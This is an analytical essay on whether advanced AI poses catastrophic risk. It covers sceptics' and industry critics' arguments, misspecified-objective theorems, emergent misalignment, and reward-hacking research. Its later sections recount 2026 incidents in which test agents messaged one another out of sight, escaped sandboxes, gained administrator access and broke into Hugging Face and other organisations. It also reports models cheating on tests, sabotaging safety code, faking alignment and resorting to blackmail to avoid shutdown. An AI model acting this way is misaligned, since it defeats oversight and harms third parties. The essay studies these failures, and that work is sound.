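The case for AI as normal technology doesn't depend on AI being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had adopted their view after OpenAI released GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. Other sceptics, such as LeCun, who called language models an "off-ramp", do think that present methods will fall short. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is another prominent critic of these models.

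Later events have weakened some claims that AI will not end civilization. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that none of the things a catastrophe would require had appeared in sixty years, including strategic misalignment and machines that improve themselves. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An article from the University of Sydney argues that the agents were only trying to solve the test they had been given, and that the attack showed bad security rather than an emerging superintelligence. That seems right. But the theory of instrumental goals predicts this kind of behaviour, in which a system breaks into something because that helps with its task, and the theory doesn't require the system to be superintelligent.

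Even when there were no clear signs that AI was on course for catastrophe, their absence was weak evidence that it wasn't. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that it is on that course. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance that you would see no clear signs yet, and if it isn't, you would certainly see none. After seeing none, your estimate should fall to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.90), or about 8 percent. A sceptic would have to show that the signs should have appeared by now to justify a much bigger fall.

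Doubts about whether language models can do difficult reasoning have held up least well. In 2025, some experts doubted that AI would solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who thinks predictions of doom are irresponsible, accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many of the claimed results are correct. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it is no longer plausible that such systems can only repeat what they have read.

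Klainerman doubts that AI systems can invent new concepts. Training improves a system according to a score that people supply, and he asks what score could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also distinguishes improving one part of AI development from sustaining the whole process. The AI system AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on, but people still directed the work. He compares this to biology, where researchers can make many components of a cell but can't assemble them into a living one. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees about new concepts and expects AI to propose insightful definitions and conjectures within a few years.

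So the doubts about new concepts, self-improvement without people, and timing still stand. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects the idea that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes a passage in which he says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but gives a plausible picture of how people at the leading companies think.

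These doubts are only partly reassuring because a system could be dangerous without making discoveries like Einstein's. Carlsmith's first premise requires it to outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or running a business, which rarely require a new theory of physics. LeCun's objection also applies only to language models. If he is right, we may have more time, but the same questions will return when somebody builds the better design he has in mind.

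### Does the fear serve the industry?

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, thinks that claims about AI wiping out humanity are mainly a business tactic. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he gave three motives at a conference in New Delhi in October: frightening claims bring free publicity, persuade investors that the technology must be powerful, and encourage governments to pass rules that would block free AI models. He said these free models threaten companies that have spent billions on their own. He added that businesses have an incentive to blame a "rogue AI" for what they did themselves, though he acknowledged that controlling these systems still requires important engineering work.

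The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and that calling the inventions dangerous adds to the myth. He thinks the companies now believe it themselves. He complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology, and hardly asked where their claims came from.

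Ng and Ball give good reasons to be careful with what AI companies say. But someone can have a motive to make a claim whether or not it is true. If a burglar-alarm company says that burglaries are rising, its motive is a reason to rely on the police figures instead, but not to conclude that burglaries are falling. Similarly, if AI companies would talk about extinction regardless of the risk, their warnings aren't evidence either way, and we have to rely on other evidence. The worry also can't have begun as the companies' marketing, because Wiener and Good raised it decades before these companies existed.

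It is also unclear how much the fear has helped the industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT made people more interested in investing in AI and that the resulting rush made them more worried, so the investment may have caused the worry rather than the reverse. The Los Angeles Times column cites reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares warns of "existential risks to humanity". This warning seems unlikely to be an advertisement, because the risks listed in a prospectus give people reasons not to buy. But companies also list unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers believe it.

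Some people have warned of the danger even though doing so went against their own interests. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. It is less clear whether Hubinger's warning goes against his interests, because he still works for Anthropic. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called such warnings "cheap" and "made up" on the day Ng spoke, runs a company that sells chips to AI builders.

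A sincere prediction can still be wrong. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says predictions are guesses and our wishes influence them. She suspects some warnings are partly marketing. But she thinks many executives feel safer than they are because they have fortunes and bunkers, which would lead them to underestimate the danger.

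### Does it distract from present harms?

At a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. Many critics conclude that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why we shouldn't care about both.

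Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about AI as a threat to human existence distracts people from its immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with about 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi presented AI's risks in different ways, including as a threat to human existence, and measured what people worried about afterwards. If the distraction argument were right, people who had read about extinction should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

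*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, says that doomsday accounts made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. In all conditions, people worried more about current harms than about catastrophe. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have biased the result in their favour.

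The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading something, and institutions may behave differently. A person can take on a second worry without dropping the first, but a ministry with ten AI specialists has to divide their time between extinction and fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is an open question. Even if fear of extinction did distract institutions from harms such as fraud, that would be a reason to spend money differently, not evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

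### What would still protect us from careless builders?

The limits on power, slow adoption and the weaknesses of present methods would all lower the probability of catastrophe even if every builder were careless. A reckless company can't speed up a clinical trial, force a hospital to trust its software, or deploy a dangerous system that nobody knows how to build. Good defences also help against a system whose builder never tested it. The charges of hype and distraction would not change the probability, because they concern how people talk about the danger.

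Suppose builders are so careless that Carlsmith's second, third and fourth premises are certain, meaning that if dangerous systems are possible, people build and deploy them and the systems do enormous damage. Carlsmith gives a 65 percent chance that such systems become possible by 2070 and a 40 percent chance that the damage grows until humanity permanently loses power. Multiplying these gives a rough risk of 26 percent. If doubts about present methods halved the first figure, and limits on power and slow adoption halved the second, the risk would be 6.5 percent.

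The halving is only an illustration, and someone who finds these arguments very convincing could cut the figures much further. But they would have to cut them a lot before concluding that careless building is safe. With smaller cuts, the risk still depends heavily on whether builders can make their systems do what they want.

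## Can builders make a system do what they want?

Builders can get today's models to do roughly what they want in most situations, and they have become better at it since 2025. Nobody has shown that these methods will still work on systems whose actions people can no longer follow, and even one of Anthropic's most optimistic researchers calls that problem unsolved.

A system can end up with a bad goal in two ways. Its builders may state the wrong goal, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food did too. Or they may state the right goal but train a system that pursues a different one. Writing a better goal solves only the first problem, because in the second the stated goal was already right.

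### A measure that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about the kind of mistake Midas made. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a score that depends on only some of them. All the features compete for the same limited resources. The robot changes the world step by step to raise its score as far as it can, and ignores the features the score omits.

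Suppose a hospital splits a budget of 10 between appointments, *a*, which its managers measure, and safety checks, *s*, which they don't. The true value to patients is ln *a* + ln *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises more and more slowly as its input grows, and falls without limit as its input approaches zero. So patients gain little from more of a service they already have plenty of, and suffer badly when they have almost none of either one.

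| Appointments (*a*), which is also the robot's score | Safety checks (*s*) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the hospital starts at (2, 8), the robot's score and the true value rise together until the budget is evenly split, and anyone who checked then would conclude that the measure was good. After that the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Between the last two rows, the extra appointments add only 0.10 to the true value and the lost safety checks subtract 4.61. As *a* gets closer to 10, the true value falls without limit.

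The theorem generalises this. Whatever incomplete score the person chooses, and however low a level of value she names, a robot that pushes the score as far as it will go eventually takes her below that level. It doesn't matter how the robot does its optimising. But the theorem needs several assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and every attribute uses up some of the shared resources.
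- If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than any level she names. (Formally, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is closed and bounded.)
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall very low.
- The score never changes, and the robot optimises it to the limit.

The hospital example shows how much the third of these matters. If a law required at least one unit of safety checks, the robot would have to stop at (9, 1), and the value would stay at 2.20 instead of falling forever.

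Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they leave the last two out of the score. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that served only revenue and engagement would give each about 7.1 and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. That would be a worse website but nowhere near a catastrophe, because variety and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem is frightening only where the things people left out can get much worse and the system is powerful enough to make them so.

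### Correcting the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes to the setup can turn the loss into a gain. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. This is hard because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has written down.

The other is to keep changing the goal. When the hospital is at (2, 8), patients gain about four times as much from a little more *a* as from a little more *s*. The managers can safely tell the robot to increase appointments, as long as they change its goal again before it has gone far past (5, 5). For this to work, the robot must not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and it must not stop them from changing its goal. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

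This model gives some support to both sides of the 2019 debate. In it, the regular correction that LeCun relied on turns an otherwise certain loss into steady improvement, but only if the robot accepts correction, which Omohundro and Russell had reasons to doubt.

A score can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which its goal can still be catastrophic. This might happen if the hospital's robot were given the score *a* + 0.9*s*, which counts safety checks almost as highly as appointments. Each unit it moved from safety checks to appointments would add 0.1 to the score, so it would move all of them, and the true value would fall without limit.

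If the system is instead given the score ln *a* + 0.1 ln *s*, which undervalues safety checks by a factor of ten, it stops at about (9.1, 0.9), where the true value is 2.11. That is well below 3.22 but tolerable for patients. So a score with badly wrong weights can do less harm than one whose weights are nearly right but which doesn't reflect people's need for some of everything. These results show that catastrophic scores can exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

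A frontier model also differs from the robot in these proofs. Builders who train a model on people's judgments don't have to list everything that matters, because a person comparing two answers can object to anything she notices. Training also stops long before any mathematical limit. The theorem is more relevant to what people can't notice. If nobody checking a program can see its security hole, the score omits security, just as if the builders had forgotten it. More capable systems will probably produce more work that people can't check, so this problem should grow.

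### When training teaches the wrong lesson

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The researchers trained AI systems on a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the player often ran past it to the end. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, so the systems could not tell from the reward which goal was intended.

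Language models can learn lessons much broader and stranger than the examples they are trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and an assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

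In a second version, the people in the examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but a model trained on these examples showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The model trained on the first version seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly give a customer a faulty program, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

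Models that show this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, answer some questions terribly and others normally after retraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict its scores on them afterwards. Builders might use this to look for weak spots before training. The researchers also tried different training schedules to see whether any would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

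No company would deliberately train its product on sabotaged code, so Betley's experiment doesn't show that ordinary training causes such damage. A more worrying possibility is that builders reward something similar by accident. Anthropic's researchers investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on.

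The model learned to cheat, which is called reward hacking. At about the same point, it also began to do things nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Further training on people's judgments made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

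The researchers' most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Like Betley's control, this suggests that what a model learns from an action depends on what the action appears to mean.

The researchers had deliberately made cheating likely, so their figures don't measure how often the same thing happens in normal training. Anthropic published some evidence on that in an assessment after its models broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026. It described a fault it calls *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with its task. Anthropic found examples in its records of training by reward, but they didn't become more common as training went on. It found no single root cause, but adding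 more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the fault.

All these experiments involve one model at a time. Anthropic has also studied teams of AI agents working towards a common goal, and found that their solutions were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. Builders who can make each agent do what they want may therefore still have a problem when many agents work together.

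### Wouldn't a clever system know what we meant?

Pinker was largely right that a clever machine would understand what its owners meant. Frontier models don't need to be told that a request to cure a patient's headache rules out killing the patient. The models in Betley's experiment also responded to whether a customer wanted insecure code for a class or was being cheated, although the code was the same in both cases.

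A system can understand an intention, though, without acting on it. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, justified fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. Anthropic also re-ran another model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record of one of the 2026 break-ins, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the computers it was attacking were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

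In a similar experiment, however, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, became significantly less likely to continue the attack once the researchers had added clues that nobody had authorised it. Both models could understand the clues, so the difference must lie in how much that understanding affected what they did. This suggests that training can make a model act on what people intend, which is somewhat reassuring for builders. It also casts some doubt on Pinker's view that this would come with intelligence.

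We should be careful about how much we infer from what a model writes, because its actions are better evidence than its explanations. Anthropic at first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had written. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

### The case that training gives fine control

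*AI Is Easy to Control*, a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is the most direct defence of the second premise. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

They point out that AI builders have tools that parents lack. Parents can praise or punish a child but can't change the child's brain directly, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. A builder can read and change every number in a model, copy it, run the copies through the same situation thousands of times, and undo any change that turns out badly.

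They also think training leaves little room for a secret plot. Any part of the model that plotted against its builders would add nothing to the score, so training would tend to repurpose it. Finally, they expect a model to learn early on what people value, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone, because human values are everywhere in the text it reads. Later training would then build on those values.

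Builders will still be able to read and change the numbers in a model far more intelligent than they are, so this reason for optimism, unlike most, doesn't depend on the system being weak. But they can read a number without knowing what it does. Training also changes the numbers based only on the model's score. If an honest model and a deceptive one would behave identically in every training exercise, they would get the same score. The honest one's only advantage would be that it doesn't use computation on a plot, and that may be a small advantage if the plot is mostly to wait.

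Both sides can use Betley's experiment as evidence. Training GPT-4o on six thousand examples, a tiny fraction of what it had already learned from, changed its behaviour on subjects that weren't in the examples. This confirms that training is powerful, though builders don't seem to control its effects precisely. But if a small amount of bad data can have such broad effects, a small amount of good data might too, and companies have some evidence that it does.

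### Why a leading alignment researcher is optimistic

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives that evidence in his essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Its subtitle adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early in 2025 he was nervous because builders were using much more training by reward, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied often, and, in tests, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He described his worries in an internal memo that he now says didn't age well.

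Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI system invents a scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave, and another judges the record of what happened. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. On these audits, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. He was most impressed by how little it took to reduce the kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail tests. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at similar situations, it fell to almost zero and stayed there.

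Other people close to the work describe the present similarly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, concedes that most current language models are pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which draws on intuition, as its title indicates, says that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures. But it adds that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capabilities.

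The events of that summer supported the more cautious view. Anthropic called its models' behaviour in the break-ins more severe than anything it had previously reported, so success on the blackmail tests had not prevented recklessness in other situations. Newer models later showed some progress. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because the newer models always said before acting that they thought the situation was simulated.

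Leike doesn't claim these methods will work on a superintelligence. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, they will be trying to improve a score they can neither inspect nor fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on tasks where it's hard to say what a good answer is, and Leike reports little progress.

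He thinks people could avoid having to align a superintelligence themselves by building an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it well. They could check its work because it would be in their own field and at about their own level. The system could then work out how to align its successors.

A reader raised a good objection in a comment under Leike's essay. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to catch it. Research also involves small judgments at every stage, such as what to plot or which result deserves attention, so people couldn't check just the difficult parts. The objection shows that being able to read an automated researcher's work may not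 be enough, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

The outcome may depend as much on effort as on method. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments coordinated and safety work got significant investment. He thinks the risk would probably be lower if the world tried very hard. Leike also warns that even if the problem is solvable, people still have to do the work of solving it.

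### Can AI systems do some of the work?

Leike's plan has had some early tests. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* described an AI agent that, with little human help, reduced faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, out of small models.

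Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single processor, and saw its score before trying again. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and the researchers hid one further test for each fault from them entirely. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable.

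For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20 percent. If the untrained model had scored 40 out of 100, the agents' method would have raised its score to 91 and the human method to 52.

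The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best, while the researchers submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine. The check on capability was also loose, since it could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. The models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 points in half of them.

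Some of the agents engaged in reward hacking themselves, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method to try for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the winning methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests.

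In most of this work, agents fixed models far smaller than themselves, but Leike's plan needs systems to align successors at least as capable as they are. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version Sonnet had produced scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

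That is an impressive result for 2,400 training examples, and probably the closest anyone has come to testing Leike's plan. But the two models were almost equally capable, and the audit looked for faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training by reward, which is where much of the trouble started. They also expect the hardest faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

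### What Anthropic means by a low risk

Anthropic's own overall judgment of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is reassuring. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated audit and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits people had set for it. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities and risks, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

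Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had raised the company's risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the break-ins had made the company less certain. The card gives no number for either rating. Whether a low risk is acceptable depends on the harm, and a 1 percent chance of a crash would be enough to ground an airline.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the rating. It argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. So a lot depends on Anthropic being right that its models have no such hidden fault.

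The rating also covers only existing models. The report lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Low risk today is therefore good evidence that builders can mostly control what they have built so far, but little evidence about whether they could control a system several times more capable.

Outsiders have not confirmed the rating either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but it studied whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. For now, people who want to know whether Anthropic's models behave as intended have to rely mostly on the company's own tests, which gave no warning of the break-ins.

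## Would builders find a dangerous fault before it does lasting harm?

In 2026, builders discovered several serious faults in their AI systems only after the systems had broken into other people's computers, sometimes months later. The known damage seems to have been limited and mostly repairable, so these events don't refute the third premise, which allows for accidents as long as people can still correct their causes. But the builders mostly noticed too late to stop the damage, and it stayed small partly because the systems weren't trying to cause harm.

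People believe builders would find a dangerous fault before it does lasting harm largely because earlier technologies became safe through trial and error. Trial and error worked under certain conditions, and AI so far meets only some of them.

### Why flying became so safe

Pinker's figures on accidents are the best evidence for the premise. He reports that death rates have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, which makes flying about 39 times safer.

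Pinker attributes the improvement in airline safety to people learning from accidents. Better intentions can't explain it, because the people who designed airliners in 1968 didn't want passengers to die any more than today's designers do. Andrew Ng made a similar argument in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, he said that people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but have learned to control them pretty well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that AI is now in the middle of that process. LeCun made the same point in TIME by comparing AI with turbojets.

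The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what finding a dangerous fault can require. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers changed whatever they thought might have failed, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as thousands of flights would, until the repeated changes weakened the metal and it split. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in 1958.

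Each Comet crash destroyed one aircraft, and everyone else could learn from it. Nobody could overlook a missing airliner, and investigators could reproduce the failure until they found its cause. The British government kept the Comet out of service until the manufacturer had fixed the design. The second crash happened because the airline flew again before anyone knew what had caused the first.

### Harm that engineers missed

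When one of these conditions is missing, people can take much longer to learn. General Motors engineers who wanted to stop engines from knocking found in 1921 that a lead compound worked, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and several workers died in 1924 while making the additive, but the American government allowed sales to continue after a short inquiry. Exhaust fumes did a little harm to each of millions of people, so there was no single accident to investigate. The United States didn't finish banning leaded petrol for cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

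Thomas Midgley, the chemist who found the lead additive, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928. He meant them to be safer than the gases in older refrigerators, which could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, and they passed every test they were given, but nobody thought to test for damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemists described that danger in 1974, scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production.

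Builders sometimes get no warning of a dangerous fault. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the first full-scale trial of its design. The physicists who prepared it were some of the best in the world. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

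Even in aviation, a dangerous fault may not be fixed in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty data from one sensor led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The American regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. The failure was limited and visible, and investigators had found much of its cause before the second crash, but Boeing had not finished the fix.

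An optimist can fairly reply that people eventually corrected all of these mistakes, and none came close to ending civilization. Leaded petrol and CFCs did their damage so slowly that even a response lasting decades was fast enough. The mistake made by Castle Bravo's physicists did its damage much faster, but an explosion ends by itself. An AI system that keeps acting after something goes wrong could cause harm as quickly as the bomb and, like the chemicals, go on causing it.

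### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI failure so far started in a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

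| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 26 May | In training, they began leaving each other messages on an internal service, and one reached the internet. | One team saw some of this in late May. |
| 26 June | They gained administrator access to that service. | It raised no alarm. |
| 4 and 5 July | Their heavy use crashed the service. | The security team began repairs. Its leaders did not know how significant the messages were. |
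| 8 July | They set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. | It finished rebuilding the service and restarted the tests. |
| 10 to 13 July | They found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face. | It raised no alarm. |
| 13 to 19 July | They took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation. |
| 20 and 21 July | | It connected the agents to the attack and announced this. |

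Ten weeks passed between the first message and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as an admission that it missed or failed to act on several warnings. The most serious mistake, which resembles the one with the Comet, came in early July. The security team repaired what was visibly broken, but the tests resumed before the people in charge knew why it had broken, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

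KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

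Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that wrote "We won't" and called the activity clearly unethical.

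The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's program made no such check, so nothing they stole could have improved their scores. A list of dangers drawn up in advance probably wouldn't have included this attack, because no theory of risk would have predicted it.

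OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning agents write down as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running on these tests. This is encouraging, because it means builders already have tools that can catch such behaviour. The estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI got it by trying a monitor on an attack it had already studied closely.

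### How long other faults went unnoticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. It could initially reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

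These agents didn't have to escape their sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told that it had no connection. Disconnecting the test computers from the internet, as a reader of an online essay about the Hugging Face attack suggested, would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, but Anthropic thought the computers were already disconnected.

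Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A thousand tests have only about a 4 percent chance of revealing a fault that rare, but it would appear more than 40 times a day in a system that people use a million times a day. These tests were unusually likely to provoke break-ins and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's products, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. Before the summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterwards. A random 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs.

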